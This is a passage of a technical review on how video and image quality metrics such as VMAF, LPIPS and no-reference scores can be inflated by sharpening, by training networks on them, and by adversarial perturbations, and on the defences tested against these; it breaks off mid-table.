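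People preferred the unprocessed image for all four metrics, and almost every time for VIF. This is a much clearer result than the near-tie in the group's test of VMAF filters. The HaarPSI result deserves the least weight because the metric's average score fell by 1% on the images shown to viewers. The paper also gives Bradley–Terry strengths, but their ratio is 2 to 1 for every metric. That doesn't fit the percentages of viewers' choices that went to the processed image, which range from 1.3 to 32.2%, so the percentages are safer to use. The researchers describe the test set only as "several image pairs", and a different selection might have given less lopsided results.

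Siniukov and colleagues found that PSNR and SSIM detected this kind of gaming best, because they usually fell when another metric rose. DISTS did not reveal the network trained on LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar designs. Siniukov and colleagues warn that a network trained to raise all metrics at once might be undetectable. Commercial pre-processors already aim to raise several. SMPTE's *Psychovisual Preprocessing Enables Compression Bitrate Savings* (2022), an article on later work at iSIZE, lists gains on several metrics as one of five design principles. Agreement between metrics is a useful check only if the developer didn't train on them.

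The experiment shows that the basic design, a small network in front of an unmodified encoder, can raise a respected metric while making most images look worse to people. It doesn't show that products such as BitSave make pictures worse. A fidelity term considerably limits how far a network can alter the picture, and the 2021 network improved SSIM slightly.

### Saving bits on detail that viewers can't see

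The developers' main defence is that a pre-processor can save bits without gaming the metrics. The eye misses fine, low-contrast patterns, but an encoder may spend many bits on them. According to SMPTE, iSIZE's later network learns to remove such detail using a contrast sensitivity function, which gives less weight to patterns the eye barely registers. Removing them should lower PSNR, so by this argument a drop in PSNR is not a sign of gaming.

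The idea is sound, and good encoders already do some of this, but it is hard to know which details matter to viewers. On the website of IABM, a trade association for broadcast technology, iSIZE described saving bits on elements that "perceptual metrics tell us are not important to human viewers". If the metric is wrong about some detail, a network trained on it will make the same mistake, and the metric won't reveal it.

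*Rate-Perception Optimized Preprocessing for Video Coding* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network, used by the Chinese video site Bilibili, that is explicitly trained to remove faint detail. During training, the program splits the picture into patterns from coarse to fine and penalises the fine patterns that are weaker than average. This pushes them towards zero, and zeros take very few bits to store. Strong fine patterns, such as edges, are not penalised. The penalty accounted for a bitrate saving of 3% with H.264 and 6% with H.265 (HEVC), measured by MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales.

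The complete network's results with H.265 vary much more. The strength is the share of the blended frame that comes from the network's output rather than the original frame.

| Test set | Strength | BD-rate, VMAF | BD-rate, MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UVG | 1.0 | −39.8% | −8.7% |
| MCL-JCV | 0.5 | −19.1% | −11.9% |
| HEVC Class B | 0.5 | −14.9% | −19.9% |

At full strength, the bitrate saving measured with VMAF is more than four times the saving measured with MS-SSIM. At half strength, the two are closer, and on one set the MS-SSIM saving is larger. The videos also differ between the two strengths, so strength alone may not explain the change. But the researchers also trained the network to restore blurred and noisy images, so it may well sharpen a clean source. Sharpening would raise VMAF scores far more than MS-SSIM scores.

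A BD-rate can't separate the two explanations, because a filter that raises every score at an unchanged bitrate can produce the same figure as a pre-processor that shrinks every file without changing its score. Publishing file sizes and scores separately, at the same encoder settings, would show which had happened. Removing detail should make the files smaller, while sharpening usually makes them larger. Ma and colleagues report lower bitrates at equal settings, which supports their account of at least part of the saving.

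Sharpening alone can produce savings of this size. Siniukov and colleagues cite a paper by the libaom developers in which the built-in sharpening filter reduced bitrate by 37.91% at equal VMAF, while the changes to bit allocation reduced it by only 4.69%.

It also helps to compare the network's output with the source before compression. If the network has removed only invisible detail, viewers shouldn't be able to tell the two apart. Default VMAF shouldn't rate the output above the source either, so a higher score means the network has added something.

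Testing a claimed bitrate saving requires showing viewers three versions of the video. If a developer claims a 40% saving, these are a plain encode at the full bitrate, a pre-processed encode at 60% of that bitrate, and a plain encode at the same 60%, which developers tend to leave out. If the saving is real, viewers should rate the pre-processed encode as equal to the full-bitrate one and better than the plain encode at 60%. Without that last version, the test may only show that viewers don't notice the lower bitrate.

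Ma and colleagues report that 87% of users found the pre-processed videos as good as or better than the unprocessed ones, at a bitrate about 12% lower. They don't say how many people took part or how many answered "equal". If doubling the bitrate adds ten VMAF points, as in the earlier BD-rate example, a 12% cut loses fewer than two, well below Ozer's six-point threshold for a noticeable difference. Unprocessed video encoded with 12% fewer bits might have done nearly as well.

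### Viewer tests since 2025

*Region-Adaptive Video Sharpening via Rate-Perception Optimization* (2025) uses a network to vary the sharpening across the frame and reports bitrate savings of 14.6, 15.5 and 19.1% at equal VMAF. Its control, an ordinary unsharp mask, did worse than no filter because it used so many extra bits. But the mask ran at strengths of 1.5 and 3.0, many times what the MSU group had needed in 2019, and a milder mask would have been harder to beat. In a user study with 10 videos, people consistently preferred the network's version. This is some evidence that it looks better than crude sharpening, but little evidence for the bitrate saving.

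Pang, Zhao and colleagues at ByteDance avoided VMAF in *Adaptive High-Frequency Preprocessing for Video Coding* (2025) because sharpening inflates it. They processed each training video at eleven strengths, from smoothing to strong sharpening, compressed the results, and used the no-reference metric CLIP-IQA to find the best one at a target bitrate. Their network learned to predict that choice. The videos that did best with no filter already had the highest viewer ratings, which is reassuring, since good footage needs little correction.

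Twenty people then compared the methods on 20 videos and preferred the new one, which had a lower average bitrate, to the team's earlier one. The page also showed the plain H.265 version, but participants could vote only for one of the two sharpened versions or for no difference, so the study can't show whether either sharpened version was better than the plain one.

The most thorough viewer test comes from a team at Sony Interactive Entertainment that includes Chadha and Andreopoulos. In *Perceptual Video Compression with Neural Wrapping*, Khan, Chadha and colleagues (2025) trained a pre-processor together with a second network that restores the picture after decoding. Viewers rated 72 sequences for AV1 and another 72 for VVC on a five-point scale, with the originals hidden among them. The bitrate savings at equal viewer rating were mostly in line with those at equal VMAF and equal AVQT,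 Apple's full-reference metric. For game footage, the savings with AV1 were 30.0% at equal VMAF and 19.6% at equal AVQT. With VVC they were 14.3% and 19.0%.

That result applies to the pair of networks. The team also trained each one alone and compared them on game footage with a low-delay AV1 setting:

| Networks used | SSIM | MS-SSIM | AVQT | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −25.6% | −20.8% | −21.4% | −20.5% |
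| Pre-processor only | +17.9% | +13.2% | +29.8% | −34.1% |
| Post-processor only | −2.9% | +0.4% | +4.1% | −33.3% |

The pre-processor works best alone when measured by VMAF, saving a third of the bitrate, but used alone it needs 13 to 30% more bitrate by every other metric in the table. A developer who measured only VMAF would have picked the pre-processor alone. Khan and colleagues attribute the VMAF gains to sharpening, to which they say VMAF is susceptible.

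The same paper offers some support for the 2021 network. In a retest on four sets of clips, the network saved 5.7 to 17.6% of the bitrate at equal AVQT scores. AVQT had heavily penalized the sharpening pre-processor, so these savings probably come from something other than sharpening. However, two of the network's inventors took part in the retest, and the viewers rated only the new system, which relies on a second neural network on every viewer's device.

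## Networks trained on a metric to restore or compress images

A restoration network works at the other end of the chain from a pre-processor, estimating the original image from a copy damaged by compression, noise, blur or shrinking. Developers train it on pairs of damaged and original images, and can use a full-reference metric as the loss. They train neural codecs in much the same way, but add a bitrate term to the loss. Mean squared error has long been the usual loss, but it matches viewers' judgements poorly, so replacing it with a better metric seems like an improvement.

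Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, checked whether it is one.

### Recovering a known image

Ding and colleagues first tested 17 metrics on a task with a known answer. Starting from a JPEG-compressed picture, a program adjusted the pixels step by step to improve the metric's score against the original. Because the original has a perfect score, optimizing for a good metric should recover it. The score improved substantially with every metric. The program recovered the original with a few of them, including DISTS and MS-SSIM, but with many of the others the final picture looked worse than the JPEG.

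Many metrics discard information before they compare two images. Suppose a metric compared only the average brightness of each 2×2 block of pixels. If the original were a flat grey of 50, a checkerboard of 0s and 100s would get a perfect score, so optimising for that score would not remove the pattern. Real metrics discard subtler information, but the researchers likewise attribute the bad pictures to metrics ignoring some details that matter to viewers.

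### Eleven metrics, four tasks

The researchers kept eleven metrics that were suitable for optimisation and different enough from each other. VMAF was never a candidate, because they left out metrics that combine several others. The simplest of the eleven was the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel differences. For each metric they trained one network per task:

- removing heavy noise, with a standard deviation of 50 on the 0–255 scale
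- removing motion blur
- enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction, known as super-resolution
- compressing a picture to at most a quarter of a bit per pixel, about a hundredth of its uncompressed size

Within each task, all the networks had the same design and the same first round of training with MAE, so differences between their outputs should come from the metric used in the second round. On images kept out of the training, 43 of the 44 networks scored better than their rivals on the metric they were trained on, so an ugly picture can't be explained by a failure to optimise that metric.

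Twenty-five people then compared the results on 20 test images. They saw the original between two outputs, could zoom in for as long as they liked, and chose the output with better quality. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs.

MAE and MS-SSIM gave the best results for noise removal. LPIPS and DISTS, the two metrics built on recognition networks, did best on the other three tasks, and DISTS was significantly better than LPIPS at super-resolution. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference between noise removal and the other tasks to what each requires. MAE and MS-SSIM favour smooth pictures, which helps remove noise, while LPIPS and DISTS sometimes count leftover noise as texture. In the other tasks, favouring smoothness is a disadvantage because the network has to replace lost detail.

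The losing metrics left characteristic damage:

- MAE, MS-SSIM and NLPD (a metric modelled on early vision) blurred fine texture.
- FSIM, VSI and GMSD, which rely heavily on how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, left ripples around edges.
- MAD, which compares summary statistics of the image, left white dots.
- CW-SSIM, a variant of SSIM that tolerates small shifts, laid a repeating pattern over compressed images.
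- VIF exaggerated contrast.

VIF's formula raises the score when an image has more contrast than the original. Networks trained on VIF learned to exploit this, although nobody had set out to game the metric.

### A good predictor can be a poor target

Developers often test image quality metrics on TID2013, a set of 3,000 images with 24 kinds of artificial damage, all rated by viewers. A metric's rank correlation with those ratings is a poor guide to how well it works as a training loss.

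| Metric | Rank correlation on TID2013 | Result as a training loss |
|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.90 | ripples around edges |
| FSIM | 0.85 | ripples around edges |
| DISTS | 0.83 | among the best in three tasks |
| GMSD | 0.83 | ripples, wrong brightness |
| MS-SSIM | 0.80 | among the best for noise, blurred elsewhere |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | among the best in three tasks |
| VIF | 0.65 | exaggerated contrast |

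VSI predicts these ratings best but works badly as a training loss, while LPIPS is one of the best losses despite being one of the worst predictors. MS-SSIM also predicts ratings far better than MAE, yet viewers did not show a statistically significant preference for images from networks trained on MS-SSIM over those trained on MAE in any of the four tasks.

TID2013 contains blur, noise and JPEG damage, but not the ripples that a network produces when it optimises FSIM, because nobody had optimised FSIM when the set was made. A high correlation on TID2013 therefore doesn't show how the metric would score such an image. On the networks' own outputs, in the three tasks other than noise removal, LPIPS and DISTS ranked the eleven networks much as people did, with rank correlations of at least 0.78. No other metric got above 0.60.

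More suitable rating data would only partly close the gap between how well a metric predicts people's ratings and how well it works as a training target. On images that people had rated after actual restoration, DISTS was often the best predictor as well as a good loss. But PieAPP, another neural-network metric, predicted ratings better than DISTS on one set of enlarged images (0.85 against 0.81), even though it discards too much information to be a safe training target.

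The four researchers who ran this comparison also developed DISTS, and their test set was small, at 20 images. They note that the specific artefacts depend on the network's design and on where training starts. I trust the top of the ranking less than the broader finding that several well-regarded metrics did worse than MAE.

Ding and colleagues add that a metric unfit for training can still be useful for monitoring quality or choosing among a few encoder settings, where the program has little freedom to alter the image.

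### Training a compressor on an imitation of VMAF

VMAF's software supplies no gradient, so Netflix and the University of Texas at Austin built the imitation mentioned in the first section. *ProxIQA* (Chen, Bampis and colleagues, 2019) describes how the imitation works and how it first went wrong.

The imitation is a small neural network that takes an original patch and its compressed version and predicts the VMAF score. The researchers placed it in the training loss of an existing neural image codec:

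loss = bitrate + λ · [α · (100 − predicted VMAF) + (1 − α) · pixel error]

A network was first trained to imitate VMAF on a large collection of damaged images, then frozen while the compressor learned. Its predicted scores soon approached 100, but the true VMAF scores stayed much lower. For one image, the frozen network predicted 97.74, while the true score was 5.35.

A network trained to imitate a quality metric is accurate only for pictures similar to those it learned from, and the compressor produces new kinds of damage. Because training adjusts the compressor to raise the predicted score, it pushes the compressor towards any odd pattern that the network overrates.

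Chen and colleagues addressed this by training the two networks in turn. At each step, the program updates the compressor while holding the imitation fixed. It then runs the real VMAF on the patches the compressor has just produced and updates the imitation to match those scores. When the imitation overrates a pattern, it is therefore trained on that pattern's true score. With this change, predicted and true scores agreed closely from early in training.

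The method corrects the imitation's errors about VMAF. It can't correct VMAF's errors about viewers, because no viewer takes part in the training.

The researchers also trained versions on imitations of SSIM and MS-SSIM. These are the average BD-rates on 24 photographs, relative to the same codec trained on squared error:

| Trained on an imitation of | PSNR | SSIM | MS-SSIM | VIF | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
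| SSIM | +15.9% | −21.3% | −19.3% | −4.7% | +7.2% |
| MS-SSIM | +11.7% | −11.6% | −21.8% | −3.7% | −0.2% |
| VMAF | +5.2% | −6.5% | −7.8% | −1.9% | −23.4% |

Each version shows its largest saving when measured by the metric it was trained on or a closely related one. The 23.4% saving measured by VMAF falls to 1.9% when measured by VIF, although VIF is one of VMAF's components. Still images have no motion for VMAF to measure, so much of the gain probably came through its other component, the detail-loss metric. A year later, Netflix capped how much added contrast could raise that metric's score.

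Viewers still liked the result. Forty-one volunteers compared pairs of compressed versions of ten of the photographs. For the same viewer score, the VMAF-trained codec needed 17.7% fewer bits on average than the rival codec trained on squared error, with savings of 9% to 32.3% on individual images. That is about three quarters of the saving measured with VMAF, though the two averages cover different sets of images. The volunteers chose the picture they preferred, so some may have rewarded extra contrast, and the rival codec was fairly easy to beat. Even so, this is good evidence that training on VMAF can improve a picture.

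The pixel error in the loss may partly explain this result. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the codec directly on SSIM, which has a gradient, with and without that term. Without it, the codec used 29.4% fewer bits at equal SSIM but 134% more at equal PSNR and 40% more at equal VMAF, and its colours drifted. Adding the term reduced the SSIM saving to 22.4% and the extra bits to 15% at equal PSNR and 12% at equal VMAF.

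Training a network on VMAF no longer requires an imitation of the metric. *VMAF Re-implementation on PyTorch* (2023) rebuilds VMAF so that it supplies gradients, and uses them to train a pre-processing filter. This avoids the imitation's errors but not VMAF's own, which can be large. The spoiled image in the first section, for example, scored 100.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blur from squared error has a different cause from ripples or white dots, and a better metric can't fully remove it. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that closeness to the original conflicts with a realistic look. They define the two quantities as follows.

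**Distortion** is the average difference between restored images and their originals, E[Δ(*X*, *X̂*)]. Here Δ can be any full-reference measure that is never negative and is zero for a perfect copy.

**Perceptual quality** is the distance *d*(*p*<sub>X</sub>, *p*<sub>X̂</sub>) between the distributions of real and restored images, so a lower value is better. It doesn't compare each restored image with its original, so a program that ignored its input and returned random photographs would get a perfect 0.

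When *d* is the total variation distance, a common choice, perceptual quality reflects how hard it is for an ideal observer to tell restored images from real ones. If the observer sees one image that is equally likely to be real or restored, the observer identifies it correctly with probability ½ + ½*d*, or no better than chance when *d* = 0.

A single pixel shows the conflict between low error and realistic output. In the original it is either 0 or 100 with equal chance, and the damaged picture gives no clue which. A program that always guesses 50 is off by 50 every time, for a squared error of 2,500, and no other guess has a lower average. But real pixels are never 50, so an observer can spot every restored one. A program that picks 0 or 100 at random produces pixels that look exactly like real ones, but it is off by 100 half the time, so its average squared error is 5,000.

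A developer can choose any mix of these two approaches. If the program guesses 50 half the time and draws at random otherwise, the error is 3,750 and the observer is right 75% of the time. No program can improve one of these figures without worsening the other.

Many arrangements of the blades could fit a damaged photograph of grass equally well. Averaging them all gives the lowest expected squared error, but the result is a green blur.

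A score that counts only exact matches fails in a different way. Suppose the pixel is 0 with a probability of 60% and 100 otherwise. Always guessing 0 is right 60% of the time, while drawing at random in the true proportions is right only 52% of the time, so the best-scoring program never produces a 100. Blau and Michaeli saw the same effect when they denoised images of handwritten digits and some blank squares. As the noise grew, the method that maximised exact matches returned more and more blanks.

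The general theorem concerns *P*(*D*), the best perceptual quality any method can reach with an average distortion of at most *D*. Allowing more distortion never makes *P* worse. If the distance *d* is convex in its second argument, as the common distances are, the curve is also convex, so realism falls fastest as distortion nears its minimum.

*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that the first part is almost true by definition, since a stricter limit leaves fewer methods to choose from. Two more substantial results show that the most accurate method can't be relied on to produce realistic images when the damaged picture could have come from more than one original. If a single method minimises the distortion, its outputs might match real images in one setting, but an arbitrarily small change to the images or the damage can break the match. If several methods tie for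 the lowest distortion, the outputs of at least one don't match real images.

Perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest possible squared error, which lowers PSNR by at most 3 dB. In the pixel example, the error exactly doubles. In compression, a developer can also improve realism by using more bits. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) shows that high perceptual quality generally requires a higher bitrate or more distortion.

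### Which failures the theorem explains

No full-reference metric, including LPIPS and DISTS, can guarantee realistic pictures when it is the only target and information has been lost. Blau and Michaeli did find the conflict between accuracy and realism milder for measures that compare the features of recognition networks. The conflict also applies only to methods near the limit of what is achievable. A poor method can become both more accurate and more realistic, which is how MSE training could improve pictures for years.

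The theorem doesn't explain why learned metrics can be gamed. The ripples and white dots in Ding and colleagues' test made pictures neither accurate nor realistic, so neither quality was traded for the other. Sharpening an untouched video raises its default VMAF score even though no information has been lost. Default VMAF also violates the theorem's assumption that nothing scores better than a perfect copy, because a sharpened frame can outscore the original.

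The definition of distortion doesn't cover no-reference metrics, but developers can use them as a rough measure of perceptual quality. Blau and Michaeli did this when they compared 16 super-resolution methods. They plotted NIQE, a no-reference metric based on the statistics of natural images, against six full-reference measures. In all six plots, no method fell in the corner for low distortion and good NIQE. They recommended reporting one full-reference and one no-reference metric. This is sensible if the no-reference metric is accurate, which the theorem can't guarantee.

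### PIPAL: rating invented detail

Several of the most realistic methods in that comparison were generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and another learns to generate pictures that the first classifies as real. Developers usually combine this adversarial loss with an ordinary distortion loss, and the weight between them determines how much fidelity to the original is traded for realism. The output has crisp texture, but much of that texture was not in the original picture.

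Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *PIPAL*, tested metrics on such images. They took 250 small patches with difficult textures, made 116 damaged or restored versions of each, and collected 1.13 million choices between pairs. People judged how similar the versions looked to the original. The researchers converted the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. These are some of the rank correlations for enlarged images:

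| Metric | Networks trained for high PSNR | GANs |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| VIF | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| LPIPS (VGG version) | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| DISTS | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PieAPP | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| NIQE | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Every metric does worse on the GAN images. NIQE, the metric in Blau and Michaeli's plots, is practically useless for ranking these images, though its creators did not design it to measure similarity to an original.

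Gu and colleagues suspect that small shifts are part of the problem. People hardly notice if a GAN draws a convincing brick texture a pixel or two out of place, but most metrics compare the two pictures position by position. Making the AlexNet-based version of LPIPS more tolerant of shifts raised its correlation on GAN images from 0.49 to 0.51, so most of the problem remains.

Researchers compared 12 super-resolution methods published from 2013 to 2019 to see whether better scores had led to better pictures. Until GAN-based methods arrived, PSNR and viewers' ratings broadly rose together.

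| Method | Year | PSNR | PI (lower is better) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 2017 | 25.17 dB | 5.35 | 1447 |
| RCAN | 2018 | 25.21 dB | 5.24 | 1455 |
| SRGAN | 2017 | 22.57 dB | 2.77 | 1494 |
| ESRGAN | 2018 | 22.51 dB | 3.22 | 1534 |
| RankSRGAN | 2019 | 22.11 dB | 2.56 | 1518 |

The last three are GANs. ESRGAN's PSNR is 2.7 dB below that of the best conventional method, close to the 3 dB in Blau and Michaeli's theorem, yet its rating is 87 points above EDSR's, which means that people would choose it over EDSR about 62% of the time. Researchers adopted the perceptual index (PI), a no-reference score, when PSNR no longer matched viewers' judgments. RankSRGAN has a better PI than ESRGAN but a rating 16 points lower. That gap amounts to a 52–48 split in viewers' choices, so the better PI made no visible difference.

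In another test, Gu and colleagues started from an ESRGAN image and adjusted its pixels to improve one metric at a time, holding PSNR constant. Even the images that scored best on LPIPS and DISTS had serious artefacts. Networks trained on those two metrics had done best in Ding and colleagues' comparison. But a network has to apply the same learned function to every image, so it is far more constrained than a search that can set each pixel freely.

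### Diffusion models and video

Many newer restoration methods use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps and can invent even more convincing detail than GANs. *DISRQAD* (2026) extends the rating work to these methods, with more than 100,000 judgements of 14,000 enlarged images, 10,000 of which came from ten diffusion-based methods. According to the paper, a full-reference metric may give plausible detail a low score because it differs from the original, while a no-reference metric may give a high score to detail that the input doesn't support. Realistic invented detail is harmless in the leaves of a holiday photo, but not in the digits of a number plate.

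There is still no reliable way to measure realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) calls robust no-reference measures a longstanding challenge and describes comparing whole distributions of images, as Blau and Michaeli's definition does, as more promising. Comparing distributions works for judging a method over thousands of pictures, but a streaming service also needs to know whether one film looks right.

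For video, a restoration network can run on the viewer's device after decoding, like the post-processor in Sony Interactive Entertainment's pair of networks. Used alone, that post-processor cut the bitrate by a third at equal VMAF, but by little or nothing at equal scores on the other metrics. No viewers rated it in that form, so nobody knows how much bitrate it saves at the same visible quality.

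## Small image changes that mislead metrics working without an original

Gu and colleagues made an image look worse by adjusting its pixels to improve its LPIPS or DISTS score, although both metrics compare the image with the original. A no-reference metric lacks that check. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph can raise the photograph's score on such a metric by tens of points while the picture looks the same or slightly worse. Researchers call this pattern an adversarial perturbation, and adding it an attack. They first studied this kind of weakness in networks that recognise objects.

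### What the original prevents

Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues point out in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* that any change to an untouched copy of the original lowers its PSNR. A change to a compressed picture can raise PSNR, but only by undoing some of the damage and bringing the pixels closer to the original overall.

A change to an image raises its score from a no-reference network if it produces more of the pixel combinations that the network associates with high ratings. The calculation doesn't measure how much the changed image differs from the original. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) identifies this missing reference as what attackers can exploit.

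### How many tiny changes add up

With a neural metric's gradient, an attacker can estimate the effect of a small change δ to an image *x*:

*f*(*x* + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σ *g*<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the change in the score when value *i* rises by one brightness level. If every δ<sub>i</sub> has the same sign as its *g*<sub>i</sub>, every term in the sum is positive.

A colour image of 512×384 pixels has 589,824 values, three per pixel. Suppose that changing any one value by one level moves the score by 0.0001 points (an invented figure). Changing every value in the direction that raises the score then adds 59 points. With random noise of the same strength, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel and typically move it by only 0.08 points. PSNR is about 48 dB in both cases, and very few people would notice either pattern. Real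 networks are less regular than this, and the gradient changes as the image changes, so the simple sum is reliable only for very small steps.

The gradient differs from one image to the next, but the metric applies the same learned filters to all of them, so the favourable directions overlap. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, used 10,000 photographs to find a single pattern that raises a metric's score on most pictures. They then added it to 200 other images and compared the gain with that of a pattern made for each image separately. These are the average gains for PaQ-2-PiQ, a neural metric for photographs:

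| Strength of the pattern | One fixed pattern | A new pattern for each image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2 | 28.2 |
| 0.04 | 17.1 | 39.9 |
| 0.1 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.2 | 60.9 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 79.1 | 77.8 |

Pixel values in this experiment run from 0 to 1, so a strength of 0.1 presumably means about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. Adding the fixed pattern took 2 seconds, while making individual ones took 32 minutes on a graphics processor. Shumitskaya and colleagues put the fixed pattern's gain at 70% of the individual patterns' gain on average, but at the faintest strength it is only 15%. The fixed pattern works best when it is strong enough for people to see. The researchers could make it almost invisible by concentrating it in areas of high contrast, but *Beyond Score Changes* (2024), a later paper on attacks, still judges such patterns too visible.

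The speed matters because an encoder could apply such a pattern to every frame. Shumitskaya and colleagues added patterns to 20 Full HD videos and then compressed them with H.264 at four bitrates. Scores still rose for PaQ-2-PiQ, Linearity, VSFA and MDTVSFA, but not appreciably for KonCept512, NIMA and SPAQ. MDTVSFA and Linearity were the no-reference metrics that came closest to VMAF in matching viewers' judgements, so a metric's accuracy on ordinary compressed video did not mean that its scores could not be raised this way.

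### Fifteen metrics under attack

Antsiferova and colleagues turned this kind of test into a public benchmark, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. They give several reasons someone might want to inflate a score. Developers could climb a benchmark's rankings, and some benchmarks still use LPIPS as their main metric despite its well-known weaknesses. In a 2021 codec comparison, the leaders by VMAF were not the leaders by viewers' votes, though that alone doesn't show that anyone cheated. Someone might also want to rank higher in image search, since Bing used picture quality to help rank its results, according to Microsoft in 2013. The researchers cite no case of someone using a perturbation to do this.

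The researchers tested 15 no-reference metrics, 13 for images and two for video, against nine attacks. Three attacks add a fixed pattern. Four follow the metric's gradient for each image, in one step or many, and the other two also follow the gradient but limit the visible damage. The researchers made the fixed patterns using three image collections and tested on three others: 1,000 small images, about 10,000 frames of Full HD video, and 11,346 short groups of frames from Vimeo.

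To compare metrics with different scales, they rescaled each one so that scores before the attack lay between 0 and 1. The average gain is the mean rise on that scale. The robustness score is the average of

log<sub>10</sub>(largest possible change / actual change)

so a value of 1 means that the score typically moved by a tenth of the room it had, and a value below 0 means that it left its normal range altogether. The last two columns give the shift of the whole distribution of scores under one kind of fixed pattern and under a many-step attack on each image. A negative shift means that scores fell.

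| Metric | Average gain | Robustness score | Shift, fixed pattern | Shift, each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.39 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | 1.15 | −0.02 | 1.20 |
| RankIQA | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| MetaIQA | 0.24 | 1.17 | 0.18 | 1.31 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| SPAQ | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| Linearity | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 1.28 |
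| VSFA | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 2.05 |
| FPR | 2.59 | −0.23 | 1.71 | 3.34 |

Small image changes raised FPR's score by an average of more than twice the metric's normal range. FPR uses a network to predict what the undamaged original looked like, but this evidently doesn't work as well as having the original.

MANIQA has the lowest average gain, but the average understates its vulnerability. Fixed patterns lowered its scores, offsetting part of the gains from other attacks. An attacker would pick an attack that works. Against the many-step attack, MANIQA did worse than most metrics in the table, and CLIP-IQA did best.

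SPAQ, which resisted attack in the 2022 test, is among the weaker metrics here. The fixed patterns in this benchmark had strengths of 0.2 to 0.8, compared with at most 0.08 in the earlier video test, so many of them must have been easy to see. The researchers measured the damage to the pictures with SSIM, PSNR and MSE, and did not ask viewers to judge it. These measurements are enough to show that the scores were wrong, since nobody would call patterned noise an improvement, but they don't show how many of the attacks viewers would miss.

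The more resistant metrics tend to crop or shrink the picture before scoring it, which may disrupt a finely tuned pattern. MetaIQA does neither, but it uses a relatively small network.

### Probing a metric before release

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed a way for developers to search for weaknesses in metrics using very few viewer judgements. A program makes a pair of images that one metric scores equally and another scores as differently as possible, then makes a second pair with the metrics' roles swapped. If people easily see which image in a pair is better, the metric that scored the two equally is wrong about them.

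Two simple models of contrast, for a bright square on a darker background, illustrate the method. One model takes the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the background brightness. A square of 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 110 on a background of 100 have the same difference, but their ratios are 1 and 0.1. If the first square stands out much more, the difference model has failed. Squares of 20 on 10 and 200 on 100, which have the same ratio, then test the ratio model.

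For image metrics, the program starts from a noisy picture and changes it step by step, holding one score constant while raising or lowering the other as far as possible. Wang and Simoncelli compared MSE with SSIM this way on 10 photographs at 10 noise levels. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs twice each. At low noise levels, they could only guess. At medium and high levels, they could tell apart images with equal MSE much more easily than those with equal SSIM, so SSIM did better. At the highest levels, they disagreed about the equal-SSIM pairs, where one image might have severe damage in a few spots and the other mild damage everywhere.

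The method can refute a metric but can't prove one right, because if people see no difference between the images in a pair, the program may have missed another pair where they would. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, by Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, extends the method to larger groups of metrics, again with a small number of samples for people to rate.

A standing benchmark, such as the one by Antsiferova and colleagues, takes less work to use. Developers can submit a new metric or run the published code themselves. One of the benchmark's nine attacks adapts Wang and Simoncelli's method to raise the score while keeping MSE fixed, but omits the step where people look at the results.

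### Defences, and what they cost

A defence that makes a quality metric less sensitive to small image changes can also make it less accurate, because the metric is meant to measure slight noise and blur. An object recogniser can ignore such changes, since they don't alter which object the image shows.

The easiest precaution is to check several metrics. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that patterns made for one no-reference metric have mostly worked poorly on others. But the paper aims to make patterns that do carry over, so a tester shouldn't count on this protection lasting. Attackers without access to a metric's internals can also use trial and error, but they need nearly 10,000 queries for a single image.

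*E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) protects LPIPS with randomness. Before each comparison, it applies the same random mix of shifts, mirroring, colour swaps, dimming and shrinking to both pictures, then averages the scores from many such comparisons. A pattern that misleads the network in one position usually fails when shifted or mirrored, so an attacker needs one that works on all the variants.

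To test this defence, Kettunen and colleagues altered 30 photographs to look more like unrelated pictures, while keeping the metric's distance from each original equal to that of a slightly noisy copy. Under ordinary LPIPS, the altered images differed from the originals about 16 times as much, pixel by pixel, as the noisy copies did. Under E-LPIPS they differed 3 times as much, even though the attack took the random changes into account. E-LPIPS was also no less accurate, predicting people's choices between images 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the version of LPIPS it was based on. However, it is slower, because the researchers recommend averaging at least 300 comparisons for a precise score. E-LPIPS also uses the original as a reference, so the same defence might help a no-reference metric less.

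Input purification means altering a picture before scoring it, to remove any pattern. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, tested this and other defences, 25 in all, against 14 attacks on seven no-reference metrics. These are some of the average rank correlations with viewers' ratings:

| Treatment before scoring | Ordinary images | Attacked, defence unknown to attacker | Attacked, defence known |
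|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
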